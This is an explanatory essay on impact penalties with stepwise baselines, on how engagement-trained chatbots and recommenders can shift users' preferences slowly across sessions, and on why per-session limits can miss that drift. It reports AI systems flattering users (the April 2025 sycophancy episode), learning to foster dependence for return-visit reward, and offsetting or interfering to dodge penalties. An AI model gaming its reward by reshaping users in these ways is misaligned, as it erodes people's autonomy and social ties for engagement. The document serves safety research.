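# Stepwise baselines and slow preference drift from repeated AI use

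## What is a penalty on changing what people want?

An impact penalty reduces an AI system's reward when the system changes something relative to a baseline, the state of the world or person that designers use for comparison. Researchers first developed these penalties for robots and other agents that might break things while pursuing a goal. The idea also applies to chatbots and to recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products someone sees. For these systems, the penalty is meant to keep them from changing what the user wants. A stepwise penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

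Suppose a man moves to a new city and starts talking to a chatbot every evening. He complains about work, asks what to cook, and describes an argument with his brother. The chatbot answers kindly and brings some of it up again the next night. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in any one transcript. Six months later, he would rather tell the chatbot about a bad day than ring a friend, and he has mostly stopped ringing. A change in this direction is plausible, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a month of short daily chats about personal matters moved people's stated preferences towards AI and away from other people.

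*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow with the length of the interaction or appear only over a long one. It gives the example of a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one continuous session, but may point to something more serious if it is spread over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is much the same.

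### How training can reward changing the user

A recommender typically predicts how a person will react to each candidate item, shows the items with the best predictions, and learns from what the person does next. For years, the click was the reaction that mattered most. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a move away from such short-term signals at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. The paper's ideal reward for showing an item is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set period after the item is shown, and 0 otherwise, added up over time. Return visits are too rare and too late to learn from directly, so Pinterest trains on behaviour that tends to precede them, such as saving an image or following a long trail of related ones.

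Chatbots learn in a similar way, with written replies in place of ranked items. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes and said the ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

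Other developers have tied the reward more closely to whether people come back. Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions to its replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily collected 28% more of them but was somewhat less helpful. Optimising too hard for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

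Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, includes predicted return visits in its training target. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 39 user behaviours, including agreement, complaints, signs of insight and return within a given number of days. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the signals of warmth towards the chatbot produced 97% of the predicted gain in retention from rewarding the full mixture of signals, but the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about themselves. Zhu and colleagues treated this as a failure and deployed a broader mixture, which raised retention among real users. A developer can therefore notice the problem and train against part of it, even though agreeableness alone can earn much of the return-visit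 reward.

Companies differ in how they use such figures. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but reports that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A figure that managers watch can influence which version of a model they release, even if the model isn't trained on it.

None of these rewards depends on how the person came to be satisfied. A system can earn more by finding things that suit the user as he is, but also if he becomes easier to suit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content to match them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. A recommender that completely overwrote somebody's preferences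 would still score well if the person stayed engaged. The man in the new city may not open the app on evenings when he sees friends, so a chatbot trained on return visits collects more reward if he becomes someone who stays in.

This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having a concept of friendship, because training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the reward. The incentive is stronger when the system has a long planning horizon, meaning that training rewards it for results far in the future, because an early change in the user can then lead to more reward later. Systems that optimise only for the next click can also change what people want, as a by-product. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that no one had yet measured how much of this happens outside simulations.

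### Preferences and how they move

A preference here means what a person would choose or endorse. These can differ, as when a man chooses to talk to a chatbot tonight but also wishes he were the sort of person who would ring his brother. No one can observe preferences directly, so developers infer them from clicks, messages and return visits, and researchers infer them from answers to questionnaires.

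Carroll and colleagues spell out how they infer preferences from choices. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content as a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to that person. They then assume a rule under which people pick higher-valued items more often but don't always pick the best. Using this rule, a model can infer from a history of choices the preferences that probably produced them. If the rule is wrong, the inferred preferences will be at least somewhat wrong too. They also concede that the preferences they infer are closer to momentary inclinations than to the long-term preferences the man's friends would be worried about.

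A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or chooses, measured against a stated comparison. The comparison matters because people change anyway. For example, people who move to a new city lose touch with friends whether or not they use a chatbot. All of the man's change counts as a shift if we compare him with himself on his first evening with the app, but only part of it counts if we compare him with an otherwise identical man who moved and never installed it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in circumstances among the ordinary reasons values change.

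Some shifts are welcome even when the system causes them. Few would want a penalty to stop a person from learning to enjoy cooking through a recommender, or from becoming more willing to see a doctor after talking to a chatbot. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate preference changes, which an AI system ought to follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what produced the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses its concern on shifts that are large or fast and come mainly from the system's influence, especially if they leave the person worse off. On either view, measuring how far preferences have moved is not enough. A penalty that counts every shift alike will sometimes hold back a good one, and its designers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

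Drift is a preference shift built up from many small changes over repeated sessions. On a scale from 0, where the man would always turn to a friend, to 100, where he would always turn to the chatbot, a shift of a tenth of a point each evening adds up to 18 points after 180 evenings. Drift compounds when earlier sessions make later ones more influential. If each evening's shift is 1% larger than the one before, the same 180 evenings move him about 50 points, although even the last moves him by only six-tenths of a point. These numbers are invented, but compounding could arise because a man who has stopped calling his friends has fewer other people to talk to, so the next conversation with the chatbot counts for more. Shi and colleagues describe the choice between human and AI support as path-dependent, meaning that having used one makes a person more likely to choose it again, which would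 be one route to compounding.

Habituation is a changed response to something after repeated exposure to it. The first time the chatbot asks after his brother by name, the man may find it uncanny. By the fiftieth time, he expects it and may think a friend who forgets the name is a little careless. The same message can therefore have a different effect in the sixth month than in the first week.

### The formula

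The standard form of an impact penalty comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, work done at the AI company DeepMind. In shortened notation, the system receives at each step

r(s, a) − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world and a is the action the system takes. The first term, r(s, a), is the ordinary task reward, such as a click, a good rating or a return visit. The baseline state is s′ ("s prime"). The function d measures the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of distance. In the full version, the task reward depends on the state in which the system acts, and the distance compares the state that results from the action with the baseline at that same later moment.

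Suppose a warm, flattering reply would earn 10 points of task reward and move the user 2 units from the baseline, while a plainer reply would earn 7 points and move them 0.5 units. If β is 0, there is no penalty and the flattering reply scores higher. If β is 3, the flattering reply scores 10 − (3 × 2) = 4 and the plainer one scores 7 − (3 × 0.5) = 5.5, so training favours the plainer one.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of β with two household examples. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so even a moderate penalty should stop it from knocking the vase over. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A fixed ban on irreversible changes would rule out making the omelette as well as breaking the vase, whereas a penalty allows a change if the benefit is large enough.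 This flexibility is more worrying when the change is to a person, since a large enough engagement reward can outweigh that penalty too.

Designers have two separate choices to make: which distance measure to use, and which baseline.

The distance measure determines which changes count and by how much. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that this can reach its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so that breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. They propose measuring how much the system has reduced, on average, its ability to reach all the other possible states, which makes the penalty larger for a hundred vases. For preferences, Carroll and colleagues take the items a user picked under a given recommender and estimate how much he would have valued them with the preferences he would otherwise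 have had. If he would have valued them much less, the distance is large. Any such measure depends on human judgements. Interviewed on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that an impact measure with no information about human values probably could not be useful. For example, a designer who wants to protect the man's friendships has to decide that a change in whom he confides in counts for more than a change in the music he plays.

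The baseline is the point from which the distance is measured. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the possible baselines with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and a robot earns a reward for lifting it off.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began work, with an intact vase near the start of the belt. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted, in which the vase soon breaks. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at its last step only. When the robot lifts the vase, the vase in this baseline is still travelling along the belt. One step later, the vase is already off the belt, so the baseline has it standing safely where the robot put it. Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline because it gives the robot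 no reason to put the rescued vase back.

Both inaction baselines need a no-op, an action that counts as the system doing nothing. In a simulated grid, the programmer supplies one. On AXRP, Krakovna warned that doing nothing is not so clearly defined in the real world. For a chatbot in the middle of a conversation, it might mean silence, a refusal or a bland reply.

For the man in the new city, the starting-state baseline is what he wanted on his first evening with the app. The initial inaction baseline is what he would want today if he had moved but never used the app. The stepwise baseline is what he would want after tonight if the chatbot did nothing tonight but the 180 or so earlier conversations had still happened.

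The conveyor belt example also shows a weakness in that last comparison. Suppose the robot puts a vase onto the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Comparing the two states straight after the action misses the coming damage because the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem and proposed comparing predicted futures as well as present states. But in their example a single action breaks the vase within two steps, while the man changed over half a year, with each evening contributing a little. This leaves open how a step-by-step comparison handles harm that takes months.

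## How does a stepwise comparison work when each step is a session with a person?

Researchers moved to the stepwise baseline because both older baselines rewarded robots for behavior nobody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated world to show each problem.

The starting-state baseline fails in a test set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. A robot has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. Because the dish is uneaten in the starting state and eating it can't be undone, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, and the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away. Robots trained with this baseline removed the dish under both of the distance measures that performed best across all the tests. Krakovna and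 colleagues call this interference. A recommender with the same baseline would lose reward whenever a user changed for reasons of her own. If a friend got her interested in climbing, the recommender could reduce its penalty by hiding climbing videos.

The initial inaction baseline does not penalize the robot when the customer eats the sushi, because the customer also eats in a world without the robot. It fails with the vase on the conveyor belt, where the robot earns 50 points for lifting the vase off in an episode of 20 steps. Without the robot the vase would break, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline and is penalized at every step. Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain. A robot that lifts the vase and leaves it alone finishes with 50 − 30 = 20 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt a step or two later, it can finish with more than 40. Five of the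 eight versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline made the robot put the vase back. This is usually called offsetting, which means undoing an effect of one's own earlier action in order to return to the baseline. A tutoring chatbot that got a pupil to like algebra would likewise be penalized every day for that change, and could end the penalty by making her dislike algebra again.

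Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it collects the reward, and not afterward, because the rescued vase is then part of the baseline. It isn't penalized when the customer eats the sushi, because the customer does so whether or not the robot acts at that step. Doing nothing is never penalized, since the actual state and the baseline are then the same. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for these reasons. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests for side effects in simulated worlds, adds that the baseline works for tasks with no fixed end. That matters for a chatbot, because there is no final session at which to add up the results.

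Turner and colleagues also explain the assumption behind each baseline. The starting-state baseline suits a world that people have already arranged well, and the initial inaction baseline suits one that would arrange itself well if left alone. The stepwise baseline suits a world that keeps rearranging itself in response to what the system does, partly because people respond. This assumption is reasonable, since people do adjust to new things in their lives. But once someone has adjusted, the next baseline includes the adjustment, whether or not it was good for them.

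### From a vase to a viewer

With a person, the comparison for a single session goes like this:

1. Estimate the person's preferences as the session begins, u_t.
2. Let the session happen.
3. Estimate the preferences afterwards, u_{t+1}.
4. Estimate what they would have been at that same moment if the system had done nothing in this session, after exactly the same earlier sessions. Call this u′_{t+1}.
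5. Subtract β · d(u_{t+1}, u′_{t+1}) from the reward.

Suppose a woman watches short videos on the train home. Before Tuesday's session, her taste for cookery is 6 out of 10 and her taste for political rows is 3. The feed shows her several rows, she watches them to the end, and her tastes move to 5.9 and 3.3. If the feed had done nothing on Tuesday, they would have been 6 and 3.1, because her colleagues are talking about an upcoming election. The differences between the two outcomes add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so with β set at 2 the feed loses 0.6 points of reward. It loses nothing for the 0.1 rise that came from her colleagues. On Wednesday both sides of the comparison start from 5.9 and 3.3, so the feed isn't penalized again for Tuesday's change, but it would be penalized for steering her back to cookery.

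Both sides of the comparison also have to share more than the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) model a feed as a repeated cycle in which the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and her internal state changes. In their simulation, that state includes what she expects the feed to show her, and this expectation influences what she comes to like. Two viewers with identical tastes could therefore react differently to the same videos if only one has learned to expect political arguments.

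Suppose the man in the new city, who has begun to confide in a chatbot, is at 40 before tonight's conversation on the earlier scale from 0 (always a friend) to 100 (always the chatbot). Afterwards he is at 40.3. If the chatbot had done nothing, he might have watched television and stayed at 40, or phoned his brother and dropped to 39.8. The same conversation therefore counts as a shift of 0.3 if he would have watched television and 0.5 if he would have phoned his brother.

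Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted if he had skipped a session. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving their robot a perfect model of its grid, so it could calculate the exact result of doing nothing. No such model of a person exists, so designers have to estimate the result from other people's histories or from experiments that withhold the system from some users.

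Researchers who evaluate coding agents face much the same estimation problem. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) defines the effect of a single step as

E[ Y(a′) − Y(a) | history before step t ]

Here a is the action the agent took, a′ is an alternative, Y is the final outcome, and E means the average over everything that chance could change. The vertical bar means that the earlier history stays as it actually was. The paper contrasts this with restarting the task from the beginning, which discards the history and measures something else. Comparing the man with a newcomer who opens the app for the first time tonight might be useful, but it isn't a stepwise comparison because it also discards the history.

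### What counts as one step

In a grid, a step is one move. An app has no such natural unit, so a designer could define a step as a single reply, a session, a day, or the time between two model updates.

Suppose the chatbot keeps the man talking until two in the morning. The next day he is too tired to meet a colleague for a drink. After he has cancelled a few times, the colleague stops asking. If the step is a reply, each comparison covers about a minute of extra talk and shows almost no effect. A session-long step includes the whole conversation's effects on him up to when he closes the app, but it ends before the tiredness matters. A step of 24 hours, counted from the start of the conversation, would include the missed drink. The step would have to last for weeks to include the end of the invitations.

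Some penalties also include a prediction of what would follow over a fixed number of steps if the system then did nothing. The planning robots in Turner and colleagues' experiments looked as far as the ninth step. How much time nine steps would cover for the man depends on what counts as a step. The table is based on one 20-reply session each evening and one model update from the developer each month.

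| Step | What both sides of the comparison share | What nine steps cover | Steps in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Earlier evenings and tonight's conversation so far | Just under half a conversation | 3,600 |
| Session | Earlier evenings | Nine evenings | 180 |
| Day | Earlier days | Nine days | 180 |
| Model update | Everything that happened under earlier versions | Nine months | 6 |

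A session and a day look alike in the table, but the choice between them affects whether the comparison includes the man's decision to open the app. If notifications draw him back four times in one day, a comparison for the fourth session begins after he has opened the app, so it takes that visit as given. When the step is a day, doing nothing means sending no notifications that day, so all four visits can count as the system's effect.

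The length of a step also affects what a system can learn to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a kind of influence takes at least N steps, a system that plans fewer than N steps ahead cannot carry it out during training. A change that takes 60 evenings needs 1,200 steps if a step is a reply, but only two if a step is a month. We therefore learn very little from a developer's report that a system "looks ten steps ahead" unless we know how long a step is.

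If each step lasts a month, a developer can't tell from the comparison which of 600 replies to discourage, and the estimate is less certain because much else happens to a person in that time. Treating each model update as a step has one practical advantage, because the obvious no-op is to keep the old version. In principle, OpenAI could have compared people using its flattering April 2025 update with people still using the previous version. That comparison would not have measured how the older version had already affected both groups.

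In the rest of this discussion, a step is a session unless stated otherwise. A session is long enough for a conversation to develop and short enough for a developer to connect the result with what the chatbot wrote. *Long-term Measurements* gives the example of a user who mentions distress ten times, and treats this as more worrying when the mentions come in ten weekly sessions than when they all come in one. Yet the weekly mentions are split across ten comparisons, while ten mentions in one session fall within a single comparison.

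### What counts as doing nothing

As Carroll and colleagues put it in their 2024 paper, to say that a system influenced somebody, we have to answer "relative to what?" Their answer is a policy that always takes the no-op, which they assume exists. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that a baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful, but it leaves open how to choose one. Apps that people use every day have several possible baselines, and how much influence we find depends on which one we choose.

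Silence is the most literal baseline. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives an empty string, a reply with no text, as an example of doing nothing. Measured against silence, every effect of the conversation counts as influence, including any help it gives. But silence has effects too. A man who finds the app closed for the evening may ring his brother. If he has just typed that he had a horrible day and gets no reply, he may feel snubbed, or think the app has broken and keep trying. A closed app and an empty reply are different baselines, and a designer who writes "no output" into the code has chosen the empty reply, perhaps without meaning to. A feed has the same ambiguity, though a blank page is less likely to hurt anyone's feelings.

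Using a neutral reply as the baseline avoids the snub. Such a reply might answer his question in a sentence or two, without praise and without asking how he feels. The comparison then counts only the influence that the chatbot's warmth, flattery or persuasion adds. But he spends the evening with the chatbot in both cases. If a bland conversation would have left him at 40.2, the warm one that left him at 40.3 counts as a shift of only 0.1. Compared with an evening on which he rang his brother and ended at 39.8, the shift is 0.5. If most of his change comes from having the chatbot to talk to at all, this baseline misses most of it. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral, which is hard for a question about cooking and much harder for a question about whether he should forgive his brother.

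For a recommender, the baseline can be a random feed, an option that chatbots lack. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal in which the user could see and take in all the content there is. No one can collect data on such a user, so they used randomly chosen items to approximate having no recommender. This baseline counts the recommender's choices as influence, but not the hours spent watching or the contents of the catalogue. If two-thirds of the videos on the platform are political rows, a random feed will also push the woman on the train towards them, and the penalty will treat that push as natural.

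Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also use a default course for people's preferences, but for a slightly different purpose. They calculate a system's reward as if the user's preferences had followed that default, so the system gains nothing by changing them. They suggest three ways of setting the default: work out what would happen under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences drift by themselves, or freeze the preferences where they are. In their simulation, which assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see, even random recommendations caused some drift. Freezing is the simplest option, but using frozen preferences as the baseline for a penalty would bring back the sushi problem, because the system would be penalized for any change the person made unaided.

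The last candidate for the baseline is a person doing the same job. *Constructive Alignment* measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI system and under a reference policy, and limits that distance both at each step and in total. It suggests that for education the reference might be a human tutor. A chatbot that gets a pupil to enjoy algebra then incurs no penalty if a tutor would have done the same, but it does incur one if it leaves her bored when a tutor would not have. The method compares two whole courses of tuition, though a designer could apply it to one lesson. For the man in the new city, the reference might be a good friend or a therapist, either of whom would probably have asked by now whether he was seeing other people. This baseline seems closer to what most of us care about, but it no longer represents doing nothing. It requires designers to specify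 what a good influence looks like, and impact penalties were supposed to reduce the need for that. It may also compare the chatbot with help that the man could never have found or afforded.

### When the person already depends on the system

The choice of no-op matters most for people who have come to rely on a system. Suppose the man's distress is 6 out of 10 on his first evening with the chatbot, and the conversation brings it down to 3. If the chatbot had been silent, he would have rung his brother and ended at 4. Compared with silence, the chatbot has lowered his distress by one point.

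Eight months later he arrives in the same state, and the same sort of conversation again brings him down to 3. By now he depends on the chatbot and there is no one he feels able to ring. If the chatbot stayed silent, he would go up to 8. The stepwise comparison therefore gives an improvement of five points, although the chatbot is no more comforting than it was on the first evening. The baseline has got worse because he has lost his alternatives, partly as a result of using the chatbot.

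The size of the penalty depends on the distance measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested measures that count only losses and others that count any difference. If only losses count, the conversation incurs no penalty, and a developer looking at the data would conclude that the chatbot helps this man more than almost any other user. If every difference counts, comforting him is a large effect and incurs a large penalty, while silence incurs none. A high enough β would then train the chatbot to ignore a man in distress. *SafeLife 1.0* warns more generally that a stepwise baseline may favour inaction exactly when safety calls for action. A measure that looked only at his preferences might compare 80.1 after the conversation with 80 after silence, which would give almost no penalty. In all of these versions, the penalty leaves out the fact that he is already at 80.

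The same problem arises with cars. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, which is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline because each comparison starts from a moving car. An initial inaction baseline can also fail if the system takes over while a human is driving. The equivalent would be a man who was already dependent on another chatbot when he started using this one.

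When doing nothing would lead to disaster, the comparison doesn't penalize smaller harms that the disaster would also have caused. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot driving along a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway. Suppose the chatbot encourages the man to skip a colleague's birthday party and stay in to talk. If silence would have left him too upset to go, he misses the party either way, so the chatbot gets no penalty for encouraging him to skip it.

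A gentler no-op creates a different problem. In an Alignment Forum post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna describes a car that has accelerated towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. The car keeps its speed unless the system acts, so running the light is now the default and incurs no penalty, while braking probably would. Suppose, similarly, that the no-op for the chatbot is its usual kind of reply, which would leave the man at 80. A reply that persuades him to ring his brother might bring him down to 79. If the distance measure counts changes in both directions, that is a shift of 1, ten times the shift from a warm conversation that takes him to 80.1. The chatbot would therefore be penalised more for helping him to need it less than for carrying on as usual.

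Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but note that this is hard to define without referring to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible. For the chatbot, the equivalent default might be a short, kind reply that gets the man through the evening and suggests ringing someone tomorrow. If that reply would leave him calm and at 79.8, a flattering conversation that leaves him at 80.1 counts as a shift of 0.3, and the penalty applies again.

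I think this is the most promising no-op for a dependent user, but someone has to decide that relying on the chatbot less would be good for him. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that such decisions are sometimes necessary. It concedes that comparing a system with no intervention is not enough when existing preferences already involve harm, as in addiction, and that intervening may preserve the person's agency. Even with this no-op, tonight's comparison starts with the man already at 80. The penalty can discourage the next 0.3, but it will not count any drift it missed on earlier evenings.

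## How can every session pass the test while the person changes a great deal?

A chatbot passes a stepwise test if no session changes the user's preferences by more than a set limit, compared with the chatbot doing nothing that evening. It can pass every time and still change those preferences a great deal over many sessions, because the small changes can add up.

### One hundredth at a time

Let x be the shift of the man in the new city: the distance between where he is now and where he would be if he had never opened the app. At 0 the chatbot has made no difference. At 1 it has taken him the whole way from always turning to a friend to always turning to the chatbot. Each evening's conversation moves him 0.01 in that direction. His brother still rings now and then, though, so 1% of whatever shift he has built up fades each day, whether or not he uses the app. This gives

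x(t+1) = 0.99 · x(t) + 0.01

He starts at 0 and reaches 0.01 after one evening and 0.0199 after two. After 100 evenings he is at 0.634, nearly two-thirds of the way.

On the hundredth evening he begins at 0.630. He would drop to 0.624 if the chatbot did nothing, and with the conversation he ends at 0.634. The difference is 0.01, just as it was on the first evening, because both figures include the effects of the previous 99 conversations. If the designers set a limit of 0.02 per session, no session exceeds half of it.

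How long the effects last matters as much as how big they are. If each session has an effect e, and a share c of the shift carries over from one day to the next, the shift from daily use approaches e / (1 − c). With e at 0.01 and c at 0.99, that is 1, the whole scale. If only half carried over, the shift would never exceed 0.02. A limit of 0.02 per session would therefore hold the shift to 0.04 if half of it vanished overnight, but would allow a shift across the whole scale if 99% of it lasted. Designers can't choose a sensible limit without knowing roughly how much of the shift lasts.

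*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar mistake in safety testing, called trajectory neglect. A tester samples a system's replies, finds nothing unacceptable and concludes that the system is safe for sustained use. In the paper's example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it harder to consider other explanations.

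### When the charges cover the drift

A stepwise penalty with no limit does better than this. It penalizes the chatbot by 0.01 for every session (before multiplying by β), so the penalties over 100 sessions add up to 1.0, more than the actual shift of 0.634.

To see why, imagine 101 copies of the man. The first never uses the chatbot, the second uses it for one evening and then stops, the third stops after two evenings, and so on up to the last, who uses it on all 100 evenings. Each copy has one more session than the copy before. That session moves the two 0.01 apart, and the gap can only shrink afterwards because neither uses the chatbot again. The first and last copies are therefore at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 apart. The same argument works for sessions of any size, as long as the gap between two copies doesn't widen once both have stopped.

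The gap between the total charges and the man's actual shift would sometimes widen. Suppose friends who hear from him less often also invite him out less often, so that his shift grows by 2% a day even when he leaves the app alone. That growth would happen even if the chatbot did nothing, so each session still counts for only 0.01. He reaches the end of the scale on the 56th evening, when the charges total only 0.56. The charges can similarly miss effects that appear only long after a session.

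Even where the sum does cover the drift, several ordinary design choices can undo the protection.

One reason is that the penalty may ignore every change below a limit. Designers have reason to want a limit, since few people would object to a change of 0.01 in an evening. But ignoring changes below 0.02 cuts the total penalty in the example from 1.0 to 0. The cap on total distance in *Constructive Alignment* would catch the drift if designers could measure the total.

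Measurement error also weakens the penalty. Suppose the estimate of each session's effect has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.05, five times the effect. If the penalty counts differences in either direction, error alone would give a chatbot with no influence an average penalty of 0.0399 per session. The man's chatbot would get an average of 0.0407. Training would have only this difference of 0.0008 to act on, which is less than a tenth of the real effect.

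Factories face a version of this problem. A standard control chart, called a Shewhart chart, commonly raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from normal. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the deviations and keeps their signs, so random errors tend to cancel while a steady shift builds up. Maghsoodloo (2013) writes in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* that the chart's main use is detecting gradual shifts. The SAS software manual *XCHART Statement* recommends the chart for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. It cites a 1976 finding that a cumulative-sum chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects that shift about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart.

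The man's shift is only 0.2 standard deviations per session, so even this method would be slow. After 100 sessions the signed sum would be about 1.0, with a typical error of 0.5. Averaging over 10,000 users would shrink the error for a single session to 0.0005, but the developer would then know only about the average user, and Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a subgroup that comes to harm. The whole shift of 0.634, however, is more than twelve times the error of a single measurement, so the developer could easily see it with the right person to compare him with.

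Squaring the distance is a third way to miss the drift. Engineers often square differences so that large ones count for much more than small ones. Here each session's penalty becomes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and 100 sessions add up to 0.01. A single session that moved the man by 0.634 would have a penalty of 0.40, forty times as much. In general, splitting a change into n equal steps divides the total penalty by n, so training against such a penalty favours slow influence over sudden influence. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a plain sum over time without squaring, but noted that other distances could easily replace it.

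The last problem is that the penalty weight, β, can be too low to prevent drift. Suppose a warm conversation earns 1 point of reward and shifts the man's preferences by 0.01, while a plainer one earns 0.8 and shifts them by 0.002. With β at 20, the warm conversation scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the plainer one scores 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76. Training therefore favours the warm conversation on each of the 100 evenings, and the man's preferences keep drifting even though the penalty counts every shift in full.

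Any β above 25 would reverse the choice, but it would also discourage a good cookery lesson that earned the same extra reward and changed the man's tastes by the same amount. The designers might be happy with a total shift of 0.05 and alarmed by one of 0.6, but a stepwise penalty can't reflect that difference, because it penalizes the hundredth session by the same amount as the first.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trial and error. For each penalty in each simulated world, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. A chatbot company would need a similar measure of how the man's life was going after half a year, and if it had one, it would have less need for the penalty.

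### When earlier sessions strengthen later ones

In the example so far, the hundredth conversation has no more influence than the first. Li and colleagues argue that accumulation can be more than a count of small events. A request may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and details that he shared for separate tasks may reveal more in combination. Drift then compounds. Another invented example is

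x(t+1) = 1.02 · x(t) + 0.01

Here the extra 2% comes only from using the chatbot, so the man's shift doesn't change on an evening off. A session's stepwise effect is therefore 0.01 plus 2% of the shift he already has.

| Session | Shift, adding up | Effect of that session | Shift, compounding | Effect of that session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
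| 36 | 0.304 | 0.010 | 0.520 | just under 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.010 | 0.846 | 0.026 |

The first 36 sessions all stay under the limit of 0.02, but together they move the man 0.52. The 37th exceeds the limit by only 0.0004. If the penalty counts only the excess over the limit, it totals about 0.05 by session 50, when the man has moved 0.85. A plain sum with no limit would again work. It would equal the shift exactly, because nothing fades or grows on evenings off.

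After ten sessions the two versions differ by only 0.013, much less than the measurement error assumed above. A trial of a week or two would probably not detect the difference, although by session 50 one version leads to a shift of 0.40 and the other to more than twice that.

The compounding equation comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). Each time the recommender shows an item, the user's interest in it changes from μ(t) to μ(t+1) = (1 + k) · μ(t) + b. The table uses k = 0.02, b = 0.01 and a starting interest of 0, so interest after t showings is 0.5 × (1.02^t − 1).

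Jiang and colleagues also prove a more general result, which implies that limiting the change in each session does not limit the total change. Suppose that no step is larger than some fixed size, and that strong interest grows, and strong dislike deepens, by at least some minimum amount per step on average. Then, under mild further conditions, interest increases or decreases without limit.

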